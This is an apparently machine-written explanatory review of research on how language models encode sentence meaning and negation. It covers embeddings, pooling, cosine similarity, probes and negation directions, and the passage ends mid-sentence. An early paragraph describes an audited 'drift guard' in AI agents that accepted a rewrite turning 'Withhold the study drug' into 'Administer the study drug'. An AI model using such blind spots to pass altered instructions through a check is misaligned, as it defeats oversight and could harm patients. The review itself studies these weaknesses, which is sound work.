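# Do Language Models Represent Sentence Meaning and Negation Reliably?

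## How a sentence becomes a vector and how two sentences are compared

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It computes on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so it first turns the words of a sentence into vectors. Software can also use these vectors to compare sentences. If the vectors of two sentences point in nearly the same direction, the software treats the sentences as having nearly the same meaning. Document search, duplicate filters and some quality checks inside AI agents rely on this rule of thumb.

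The rule assumes that a paraphrase (a sentence with the same meaning in different words) has a vector close to the original's, and that a negated sentence has one farther away. Negation is a hard case because one short word reverses the claim and leaves almost everything else in the sentence unchanged. It is also common. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025), a test of how well models understand negation, reports that about a quarter of English sentences contain some form of it.

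In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working "drift guard", which checks that a rewritten instruction still means what the original meant. In one test item, the original instruction began "Withhold the study drug" and the rewrite began "Administer the study drug". The pair scored 0.9608 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The guard raised an alarm only below 0.60, so it accepted the rewrite.

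### Tokens, layers and attention

The model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Depending on the model, "unhappy" may stay whole or split into "un" and "happy". The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, which is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, so a ten-token sentence has 320 hidden states in Llama.

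Each layer adds something to the vector and does not replace it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write the final hidden state of a token as a sum:

h = E + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (A_L + M_L)

Here E is the starting vector, L is the number of layers, Aᵢ is what attention adds at layer i, and Mᵢ is what the multi-layer perceptron, a small network that processes each token separately, adds at the same layer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the running sum as the model's evolving interpretation of the token. They set out the hypothesis that properties correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A vector that extends far in the "furriness" direction represents something furry, and one vector can extend far in many directions at once. If the hypothesis holds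 for negation, one or a few directions would mark whether a statement is affirmed or denied.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains several parallel attention heads. For the token it is updating, a head computes a "query" vector, and for every token available to it, a "key" vector and a "value" vector. It multiplies the query with each key to get a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. Then it adds the values in those proportions and writes the result into the current token's vector. In Beckmann and Queloz's example, "A scared, winged creature", a head can copy information from the two adjectives into the vector for "creature", which makes "flies" a likelier next word than "debates".

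A model needs attention to process negation, because the starting vector of "amphibian" is the same in "is an amphibian" and "is not an amphibian", and only attention can change it to reflect the "not". In most text generators, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden states of "The", "committee" and "has" in "The committee has not approved the plan" are therefore the same as in the affirmative sentence, and any difference must appear at "not" or later tokens.

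### One vector for a whole sentence

Comparing two sentences requires one vector for each, but a language model produces one per token. Pooling reduces these to a single vector. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state, which makes sense in a text generator because only that token has had access to the whole sentence. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens, so in a twenty-token sentence, a change in one token's vector moves the average by a twentieth of that change. The word "not" therefore has little effect on the average unless attention has also changed the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

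No pooling rule is best in every setting. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compared four on a large multilingual benchmark. Mean pooling led slightly, scoring 53.6 averaged over task types, while the alternatives, which included a learned weighting of tokens, scored between 52.6 and 53.1. Its lead over last-token pooling grows with text length. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token vectors drops sharply as texts get longer, because all information about an early token has to reach the end through a single channel. Last-token pooling did better in *ReverseEOL* (2026), where the prompt limits the model to one word and so encourages it to condense the text into its last token. For reading sentiment from hidden states, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the mean slightly better in three models, but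 none of the differences was statistically significant.

The pooling method also affects which sentences appear similar. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) compared averaging the last few hidden states of a sentence with concatenating them. Averaging, which discards word order, gave higher similarity between paraphrases and lower similarity between sentences that shared only their grammatical pattern than concatenating did.

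All of these rules can be applied to a text generator, but a generator is trained to predict the next token, so the angle between two of its sentence vectors need not mean anything. An embedding model is trained to output one vector per text so that texts can be compared. Many developers now make one by retraining a generator. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with Google's Gemini, lets attention run in both directions, averages the token vectors and maps the average to 3,072 numbers. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the backward-only attention of Alibaba's Qwen3, appends an end-of-text token and uses that token's hidden state in the last layer as the text's vector.

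Both teams train on matched pairs, such as a question and the passage that answers it. In outline, the penalty for one pair is

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the question and its match, each s⁻ is its similarity to a text that does not match, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count. The loss falls as the match pulls ahead of the rest. Some training examples include a "hard negative", a text that resembles a match and is not one.

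The formula pushes apart only sentences that the training data mark as not matching. If negated sentences never appear among the non-matches, no term directly penalizes a high score for them. Zhang's team also removes from the sum any non-match that scores more than 0.1 above the true match, assuming it is a mislabeled match. This refinement would also remove a negated sentence that outscored a paraphrase by that margin, so the loss would not penalize its high score.

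### Cosine similarity and what it can hide

The usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of cosine similarity multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

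A toy example with three coordinates shows how the score can be misleading. Suppose the first coordinate represents topic, the second represents polarity (whether the sentence affirms or denies), and the third represents wording.

| Sentence | Topic | Polarity | Wording | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open to traffic (original) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The bridge is not open to traffic (negated counterpart) | 10 | −1 | 0 | 0.98 |
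| Vehicles may use the crossing (paraphrase) | 10 | 1 | 3 | 0.96 |

For the negated sentence, the numerator is 100 − 1 + 0 = 99 and each vector has length √101, which gives 99/101, or about 0.98. For the paraphrase, the numerator is 100 + 1 + 0 = 101 and the lengths are √101 and √110, which gives about 0.96. The negated sentence therefore scores as more similar to the original than the paraphrase does. Yet the second coordinate still separates affirmation from denial, since it is positive for the original and the paraphrase and negative for the negated sentence.

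The paraphrase ends up farther from the original than the negated sentence does, because paraphrasing moves the vector three units along the wording axis, while negation moves it only two, from 1 to −1 on the polarity axis. Setting the wording coordinate to zero would correct the order, since the paraphrase would then score 1, but the negated sentence would still score 0.98 because all three sentences share a large topic coordinate. If the topic coordinate were removed instead, the paraphrase would score 0.32 and the negated sentence −1.

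Real embeddings can give a sentence and its negation very similar vectors. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in "may be" and "may very well be". Their vectors from SONAR, a sentence embedding model, have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the cosine to 0.98. This is only one pair, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) cites earlier findings of high cosine similarity for pairs like "I go to school" and "I do not go to school".

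We can therefore sometimes read negation from a vector even when cosine similarity does not reflect it, as in the toy case. A low cosine similarity for a paraphrase, or a high one for a negation, does not by itself show that the model fails to represent the difference between the two.

### Linear probes and AUROC

A linear probe is the standard tool for testing what information can be read from a vector. It is a simple classifier that multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test them on examples the probe has not seen. This test is essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in a small sample. In the toy case, the weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 1 for the original, 1 for the paraphrase and −1 for the negated sentence, so a threshold of zero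 separates the negated sentence from the other two. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in an accessible form, and the model may not use it.

To compare probes with cosine scores, researchers commonly use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two paraphrases score 0.96 and 0.90 against their originals, and two negated sentences score 0.98 and 0.93. Of the four pairings of a paraphrase with a negated sentence, the paraphrase scores higher in only one, 0.96 against 0.93, so the AUROC is 1/4, or 0.25. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the AUROC, which is useful because some models give high cosines to almost any two texts.

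Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on two tasks, each time checking whether ten sentences that agreed with an original scored above ten that contradicted it. In 13 of the 18 tests the AUROC was exactly 0.000, a perfect reversal in which every contradiction scored above every agreement. The contradictions shared far more words with the originals than the agreements did, and how much of the result this explains is disputed.

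*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares linear probes with cosine similarity, though not for negation. Three chat models played 30 characters in long conversations, and the task was to identify the character from the hidden states. Linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.97, 0.73 and 0.80, while nearest-neighbour lookup by cosine on the same hidden states reached 0.77, 0.56 and 0.57. Restricting the cosine to ten directions taken from the probe recovered much of the difference, but restricting it to the ten directions along which the vectors varied most slightly lowered performance. Similarly, the coordinate that varies most in the toy case is wording, not polarity. However, the gap was much smaller, between 0.03 and 0.09, for the sentiment of single sentences, which are the usual setting for tests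 of negation.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines negation more directly, in models that match captions to images. Subtracting the vector for a concept from the vector for the same concept with "not" in front leaves a difference about 31% as long as a full embedding. These differences point in broadly similar directions across concepts, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The difference alone ranks images with an AUROC of 0.70, which is well above chance but well short of reliable. So the text encoder does register "not", but the ordinary similarity score does not use it.

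A model can also compare two sentences without first giving each its own vector. It reads both in a single pass, so attention connects the words of one with the words of the other. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, tested both methods on sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, only some of which are paraphrases. Dedicated embedding models mostly scored AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.65. A linear probe on the last token of a joint pass reached 0.90 to 0.96 in models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Giving a linear probe both separate vectors did not help, so a poor choice of similarity score was not the only problem in this test. These pairs are difficult mostly because their words are rearranged, not because of negation.

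### What counts as negation

Results on "negation" can differ because studies mean different things by it. The simplest kind is sentence negation, which denies the whole claim, usually with "not", as when "She is happy" becomes "She is not happy". Affixal negation adds a negative prefix or suffix to a word, as in "She is unhappy". These two negated sentences differ in meaning, since a person can be neither happy nor unhappy.

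Antonyms, words of opposite meaning, vary in the same way. "Dead" is true of an animal exactly when "alive" is false, so swapping one for the other negates the sentence. But something can be neither hot nor cold, so swapping "hot" for "cold" doesn't. So and colleagues count the first kind of swap as a negation and the second as only a contradiction, meaning that the two sentences cannot both be true but could both be false. "She was born in France" and "She was born in Italy" contradict each other in this sense.

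The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it covers. "He doesn't speak English fluently" is similar to "He speaks English, but not fluently", but in the second sentence the negation covers only the adverb. In "She stayed inside because it was not raining", it covers only the reason, so she still stayed inside. A system that only detects the word "not" would treat all of these sentences alike. Scope also matters when a sentence makes several claims. Denying "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" means that he failed to do at least one of the two. Adding "not" to the second half alone makes a stronger claim, because it also means that he submitted the report.

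### Three views and the points that divide them

One view is that models represent what a sentence means. Acevedo and colleagues found that in DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, the hidden states of paraphrases start out dissimilar in the first layers and become close neighbours in the middle ones. A second view is that similarity mostly follows wording and topic, which Frias's audit supports for the scores that deployed software uses. A third view is that attention computes negation correctly, but later layers override it before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues argue for this by switching components off (ablation) and by replacing their outputs with those from other inputs (patching).

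More than one of these views can be partly right, and the toy case is consistent with both of the first two. If models represent meaning, paraphrases should still score higher than contradictions when both share equally many words with the original, when the topic, author or language changes, and when the wording is chosen to mislead. If scores follow wording, that advantage should shrink or vanish in each of these tests. The third view concerns models that answer in words, and it predicts that a model can answer wrongly even when its hidden states clearly distinguish the two sentences. The right repair depends on which view is correct. If the information is present but the read-out loses it, a better read-out may be enough, whereas a model whose vectors never separated a sentence from its negation needs retraining.

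## The view that language models represent what a sentence means

If language models only reproduced familiar word patterns, without representing what sentences mean, they should fail when an instruction calls for text unlike anything in their training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by describing fictional languages to five models in plain English, without example sentences. The languages combined features that are rare or absent in real ones, so following familiar patterns would often produce the wrong answer. Across three families of rules, the outputs changed in the direction the instructions called for, and some exactly matched a translation answer key. Performance varied considerably between models, but each rule was clearly followed by at least one model.

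This is evidence about output, and a model could follow such instructions and still have sentence vectors that place a claim right beside its denial. The view discussed here is the stronger claim that, somewhere in the model, a sentence's position depends more on what it says than on which words it uses. Sentences with the same meaning should then be close together, and sentences with different meanings should be apart. There is good evidence for the first prediction, but the second is harder to establish, especially for negation.

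### Paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of the first half. They used Google's Gemini to write English sentences of six to ten words and kept about 2,000. ChatGPT then paraphrased each using a different grammatical structure, so that "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 65% or more of its words with the original. They also paired each sentence with a "syntax twin", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars" for the sentence about rules. Finally, they used language models to translate every original into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and proficient speakers checked samples.

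DeepSeek-V3 then processed all of these sentences, and the researchers compared the results layer by layer. They did not use cosine similarity for the main comparison. Their measure starts from a sentence and finds its nearest neighbour among the other originals. It then takes the paraphrases of those two sentences and asks how close they are to each other within the set of paraphrases. A rank of 1 means that they are nearest neighbours there too. The calculation runs over every sentence and in both directions:

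similarity = 1 − (1/N²) × (Σ r^B + Σ r^A)

N is the number of sentences. The first sum adds up the ranks in set B (the paraphrases) of pairs that are nearest neighbours in set A (the originals), and the second does the reverse. If the average rank is m in both directions, the formula reduces to 1 − 2m/N. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 100 gives a similarity of 0.9, and 300 gives 0.7. Unrelated sets would have an average rank of about 1,000, which gives a similarity of about 0.

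Similarity between the original sentences and their paraphrases was low in the first layers, high in the middle layers, and clearly dropped only at the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the pairs, it was about 0 at every layer. By contrast, the similarity between sentences and their syntax twins was above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers concatenated the token vectors. They interpret these results to mean that the early layers still reflect the surface of the input, which differs between paraphrases, and that later layers combine the words into a meaning that the paraphrases share.

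The rank measure compares the layout of the original sentences' representations with the layout of their paraphrases' representations, and by design it ignores any shift that affects all the representations in a set equally. It never compares a sentence with its own paraphrase. A high score therefore shows that the model arranges the two sets similarly, but not that a sentence is closer to its paraphrase than to its negation. If every paraphrase were replaced with the negation of the original, and negation moved every sentence by roughly the same vector, the layout would hardly change and the similarity would be close to 1.

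### The semantic centroid

The study's second method isolates the part of a sentence vector that carries its meaning. The researchers averaged the vectors of the six translations of a sentence and called the result its semantic centroid:

T = (t_Arabic + t_Chinese + t_German + t_Italian + t_Spanish + t_Turkish) / 6

The English original and its paraphrase do not enter the average. Since the six languages differ in vocabulary, script and word order, whatever survives the averaging should be mostly what the sentences have in common, which is their content. The researchers then removed this component from the English sentence's vector X:

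X⊥T = X − (X·T / |T|²) T

The fraction measures how far X extends along T. Subtracting that multiple of T leaves a vector at right angles to T. In the bridge example from the previous section, if the centroid is (10, 1, 0), the paraphrase (10, 1, 3) becomes (0, 0, 3), leaving only the wording.

If the centroid carries meaning, removing it should make paraphrases harder to recognise. For each original sentence, the researchers ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the correct one was in the top three (recall at 3). Guessing would succeed in well under 1% of cases. As a control, they also removed the centroid of an unrelated sentence. They also tested removing a "syntactic centroid", the average representation of sentences that share a grammatical pattern. The table gives the recall at each model's best layer.

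| Component removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| The sentence's semantic centroid | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The sentence's syntactic centroid | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| An unrelated syntactic centroid | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The best single result for the view is that removing the semantic centroid, a vector built entirely from foreign-language sentences, makes it harder to match two English sentences, while removing an unrelated vector built in the same way has little effect. Shared English words cannot explain what the semantic centroid contains. Removing the syntactic centroid instead makes matching slightly easier, as expected if grammar is noise for this task. A separate classifier that identifies a sentence's grammatical pattern shows the reverse. In DeepSeek-V3, its accuracy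 stayed at 0.85 without the semantic centroid and fell to 0.10 without the syntactic one.

The separation is incomplete, though. On the rank measure, removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity between paraphrases, so the two tests give conflicting results on whether grammar helps or hinders. Recall is still 0.66 after the semantic centroid is removed. Together, the two centroids account for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers.

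A more serious limit is that a vector recording only the topic would do well on the retrieval test. The model has to find the paraphrase of a sentence about observing rules among some 2,000 sentences about stars, inns, letters and inventions. None of these was constructed to deny the original, and the study doesn't test negation anywhere. The translations of "We must not observe the rules" would share nearly all their content with the translations of the affirmative sentence, so the two centroids might well be almost the same vector. The centroid would then be a poor guide to whether a sentence affirms or denies, even though it summarized the topic well. The toy example shows how this could happen, since removing the centroid (10, 1, 0) from the negated sentence (10, −1, 0) leaves about (0.2, −1.98, 0), which keeps the polarity but almost none of the topic.

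Shared words could also have helped the retrieval independently of meaning, because the filter allowed paraphrases to share up to 65% of their words with the original. The study included no originals longer than ten words, so the result may not hold for longer sentences.

### Why the central layers

An earlier study from the same group, *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025), used longer text. It paired English sentences of 40 to 80 tokens from novels with their translations into Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. It used a one-directional form of the rank measure, on which 0 means that one set of vectors perfectly predicts the neighbours in the other and 1 means it predicts nothing. Shuffled pairs scored 1 at every layer. The central layers of DeepSeek-V3 gave the best prediction for all six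 language pairs. Three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters had similar profiles, and prediction improved with size. Averaging many tokens worked better than using the last token alone, which suggests that the information is spread over the sentence.

The same researchers also compared text with images. They gave photographs to DinoV2, a vision model that learns from images without captions, and gave written descriptions of the same photographs to DeepSeek-V3. They then measured whether neighbours among the descriptions were also neighbours among the images. The score was about 0.10 from text to image and 0.30 from image to text. The two systems share no vocabulary and learned from different kinds of data, so this agreement is harder to explain by wording, and some of it must come from the content of the scenes. But photographs rarely show that something is not the case, so this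 result too provides little evidence about negation.

Cheng and Vaidya (2026) also point to the middle layers. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, they studied why these layers predict human brain activity better than the output layers do. They measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe its vectors, and found a peak in the middle layers. The higher a layer's intrinsic dimension, the better it predicted brain scans and electrical recordings from people listening to language. Retraining models to predict the brain better also raised both their intrinsic dimension and their semantic content. Cheng and Vaidya conclude that models and brains resemble each other because both abstract meaning from their input, not because of next-word prediction itself.

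The order in which a model learns also fits this view. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni tracked Pythia-6.9b, an open model with published intermediate versions, through its training. Syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the vectors' squared length very early in training. The semantic share grew later, mostly in the central layers.

The pattern varies between models. In Gemma3-12b, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier than in the other models and then fell to its lowest point, a dip that does not appear in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7b. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which examined how models encode properties of words such as emotion and concreteness, warns that the layer that seems to represent meaning may also depend on how researchers extract the vectors. It is safer to say that the vectors for paraphrases usually become more alike after the first layers, and are often most alike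 somewhere in the middle, than to name a layer where a model represents meaning.

### Agreement between models

Another argument for this view is that different models often arrange sentences in similar ways. If separately trained models converge on one arrangement, it might reflect something real about the sentences, most obviously their meaning. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, examined this idea in 16 models, from older ones such as BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens in the second-to-last layer.

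They start from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares how two models arrange the same set of sentences. One computes the distance between every pair of sentence vectors in model A, does the same in model B, and takes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. This RSA score is 1 if both models order the pairs from near to far in the same way, and about 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

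A high score does not reveal why the models agree, since topic, shared words, grammar and meaning all vary together in ordinary text. Wu and Khosla therefore introduced counterfactual RSA. Model A's table stays as it was. In model B's table, one sentence in each pair is replaced by an altered version:

D^(B,g)_ij = d( f_B(x_i), f_B(g(x_j)) )

Here x_i and x_j are two sentences, g is the alteration, f_B gives model B's vector and d is the distance. The counterfactual score is the rank correlation between A's ordinary table and this new one, excluding entries where i = j. If the alteration doesn't affect the layout in model B, the score does not change. A larger drop means the shared layout is more sensitive to the alteration.

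| Alteration | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Negation and polarity mismatched | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Rewording a sentence hardly changes its averaged vector, but changing its polarity changes the vector a great deal, as the view predicts. This result comes from ordinary averaged vectors, with no probe trained to look for negation.

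However, the study's other meaning changes barely altered the agreement. These included swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", and changing the grammatical hierarchy of a sentence or the order of events in a story. These changes keep nearly all the words but alter the claim. Wu and Khosla conclude that on such inputs the agreement rests largely on shared words.

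This casts doubt on the negation result, because the negated pairs differ in their words as well as their meaning. One example contrasts "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". In a set with both affirmative and negated sentences, model A might place the negated ones near each other because they share words like "nobody" and "no". In the counterfactual table, the negative word has moved to the other sentence in each pair, so pairs that matched no longer do, and the correlation falls. The correlation would fall in the same way for a model that responded only to negative words.

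Wu and Khosla partly answer this objection. If the fall came only from the difference in wording, it should already be at full size in the first layer, where vectors mostly reflect which words are present. Instead, the gap was smallest there, grew through the middle of the network and narrowed again toward the output. This suggests that later layers contribute something beyond the difference in wording, though it could be a stronger response to the cue word. Wu and Khosla accept that an alteration may change several properties and that their results do not identify the cause.

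Even if polarity is the cause, the score measures agreement between models, while software relies on distances within one model. The fall to 0.18 does show that negation moves a vector far enough to reorder its distances to other sentences. But the calculation leaves out the distance between a sentence and its own altered version, which a duplicate filter relies on. The fall of 0.25 for negation also cannot be compared directly with the fall of 0.03 for paraphrase, because the two tests used different sentences, and Wu and Khosla caution that scores are not necessarily comparable across experiments.

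Two other results from the same study weaken the argument that models agree because they represent meaning. Agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs in a large sample of web text, but near 0.10 when only the nearest 0.5% of sentences counted. A sentence, its paraphrase and its negation are normally close neighbours, so they fall in the range where models agree least. Wu and Khosla also built sets of 50 sentences that all express the same proposition in different words. Models agreed on the distances within these sets about as well (0.50) as on the distances between unrelated sentences (0.48). Since the sentences in a set all mean the same thing, the agreement within it must come from something else, such as wording, style or structure.

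### Scrambled and nonsense text

Putting a sentence's words in random order lowered agreement from 0.47 to 0.22. Wu and Khosla take this as a sign that models are sensitive to how words combine, since agreement should not have fallen if it depended only on which words a sentence contains. The results by layer support them. In the first layer, scrambled sentences agreed with the originals almost as well as intact ones did, and better than paraphrases. Within the early layers, paraphrases came to agree better than scrambled sentences, and the gap widened through the middle of the network. The same shift from words toward content appeared in DeepSeek-V3, but Wu and Khosla used a different measure and a different set of models.

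However, sensitivity to word order may not be sensitivity to meaning. Swapping "president" and "doctor" also changes the word order, but it had almost no effect. The swap produces another well-formed sentence, while scrambling produces text that no one would write, so the vectors may reflect whether a text is well formed more strongly than who did what. Models can also recover meaning from disordered input. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested them on fixed expressions with their characters in the wrong order, and the models often explained the meaning correctly but failed to restore the order. A drop in similarity for scrambled text is therefore weak evidence that its meaning has been lost.

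Nonsense text provides a baseline for how much two models agree when the input has no meaning. In a separate experiment, Wu and Khosla gave both models in each comparison the same input, with the word meanings, the sentence structure, or both removed.

| Input | Word meaning | Sentence structure | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with one invented word | Mostly | Yes | about 0.48 |
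| List of real words | Yes | No | 0.38 |
| Sentence with invented content words | No | Yes | 0.34 |
| List of invented words | No | No | 0.31 |

Natural sentences had the highest agreement, so meaning and structure both seem to help. But lists of invented words, which mean nothing, still reached 0.31. This agreement must come from things like spelling, word length and how the text splits into tokens. Only the difference between a score and a baseline like this one can be evidence of shared meaning, so a raw agreement score of 0.4 or 0.5 is much less impressive than it looks.

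### Separating changes of meaning from changes of wording

The methods so far start from whole vectors. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, instead look for directions along which a sentence's vector changes when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. They collected 1,400 starting sentences in 13 subject areas, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 variants that changed the meaning. They used the hidden state of the last token as the sentence's vector and took the difference between each variant's vector and that of its starting sentence.

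From these differences they computed two matrices. S_sp (for "semantic-preserving") records how far, and in which directions, paraphrasing moves the vector, and S_sc ("semantic-changing") does the same for changes of meaning. Each is the average of ΔzΔzᵀ, where Δz is a difference vector. The useful directions v are solutions of a generalised eigenvalue equation:

S_sc v = λ S_sp v

The number λ that belongs to a direction is a ratio: the squared movement along v that changes of meaning cause, divided by the squared movement that paraphrasing causes. A large λ marks a direction that responds to meaning and ignores wording. Because a few paraphrases cannot cover thousands of dimensions, many directions would have a denominator of zero, so the researchers add a small constant ε to S_sp in every direction. They keep the directions with the largest λ, usually 32, and form an orthonormal basis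 U from them. The "invariant" part of a vector z is its projection onto these directions, and everything else is the "nuisance" part:

z_inv = U Uᵀ z

In the bridge example, paraphrasing moved the vector by 3 along the wording axis, which contributes 9 to S_sp. Negation moved it by −2 along the polarity axis, which contributes 4 to S_sc. If ε is 1, λ is 4/(0 + 1) = 4 for polarity and 0/(9 + 1) = 0 for wording, so the method keeps polarity and discards wording, as a similarity score requires. But what the method keeps depends on the changes of meaning it is given. If the meaning-changing variant had instead moved the vector by 5 along the topic axis and left polarity alone, topic would score 25, polarity would score 0, and the method would discard polarity as a nuisance.

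Dasgupta and colleagues tested the directions by intervening in nine models. They replaced the invariant part of one sentence's hidden state with that of another sentence, let the model continue, and measured how far its next-token predictions shifted, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change). The shift was 0.034 to 0.052 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.337 to 0.427 when it came from a variant with a changed meaning, and 0.974 to 0.986 when it came from a sentence in an unrelated group. Unlike the centroid result, this shows that the models' output depends on these directions. The separation was strongest in the middle to late layers, a little deeper than the peak for paraphrases in some other studies.

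The results for the nuisance part were less clear. Replacing it shifted the predictions by 0.118 to 0.149 when the source was a paraphrase and by a similar 0.109 to 0.138 when the source had a different meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the nuisance part probably mixes surface form with leftover meaning. So some content, possibly including polarity, may lie outside the directions that the method keeps.

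The main meaning-changing variants alter an attribute or the whole topic and do not appear to target negation. For the question "What is the official language of France?", one variant asks about the national currency and another about the longest river in South America. On the reasoning above, directions found from such variants should mostly encode subject matter. Negation comes up only in a separate stress test, with pairs such as "Not every student submitted the assignment" and "No student submitted the assignment". That test pools negation with reversed roles and changed quantifiers, so it gives no figure for negation alone. Its score is the share of movement that falls outside the invariant directions. This was about 1.2% both for changes of meaning and for harmless rewordings, though at different layers, so the score cannot show that the directions respond to negation.

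### A direction for negation

A study of translation partly fills this gap. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, worked with pairs of short sentences that are identical except for polarity, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and the same sentence with "not". They took 150 pairs in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. At a chosen layer they subtracted the hidden state of the affirmative sentence from that of the negated one and averaged the differences:

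d = (1/N) Σ (h_neg − h_pos)

The subtraction cancels out the topic and most of the wording, so d should point from affirmation to denial. To test whether the model uses this direction, the researchers asked it to translate new sentences and added a multiple of d to the hidden states of the source sentence. Adding d should insert a negation into the translation, and subtracting it should remove one. They counted a trial as a success only if the polarity flipped, the rest of the content stayed the same, and the output was ungarbled and in the right language.

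With English source sentences, adding a negation worked in 87% to 99% of cases across the six models, and removing one worked in 77% to 95%. Random directions typically achieved 0%. Some combinations were weaker. For example, Qwen3-4B added a negation to French sentences only 60% of the time. The directions also worked in four languages that were not used to find them, and on longer and more natural sentences.

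The results across languages are evidence against the objection about cue words. A direction computed from English alone added negations in the four main languages in 48% to 100% of cases and removed them in 77% to 99%. English "not", French "ne … pas" and Vietnamese "không" are different words in different positions, so a direction that transfers between them can hardly represent just one particular word. In 44 cases, the models had translated a negated Chinese sentence with a word like "unwilling" instead of "not", and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these. For negation, these results are the strongest evidence in favour of the view. They indicate that models have an internal marker of denial that is largely independent of the words that express it, and that changing this marker changes what the model writes.

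The researchers found the direction d using single-clause sentences with one explicit negation of the verb, so the study does not establish that the same marker handles scope, as in "not every student". They also added d at two, four or six times its natural length, which shows that the direction controls polarity but not that ordinary negation moves a vector very far along it. They worked with the hidden states of individual tokens during translation and did not compare pooled sentence vectors. In terms of the bridge example, they found the polarity axis and showed that the model uses it, but they did not measure its length relative to the topic axis, which determines whether a cosine score can tell a sentence from its denial.

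## The view that similarity scores mostly follow wording and topic

On this view, a claim and its denial score as near-duplicates because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. Ordinary negation would shift a sentence's vector slightly along the direction that marks denial, but usually too little to change which sentences count as similar.

### Early findings on masked models

BERT, a Google model, learns by filling in words hidden from a sentence, so researchers can hide a word and compare the probabilities that BERT gives to different candidates. In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger did this with statements such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", each with one true and one false completion. Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all of the affirmative statements and none of the negative ones. "Bird" was still the second most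 likely word after "A robin is not a".

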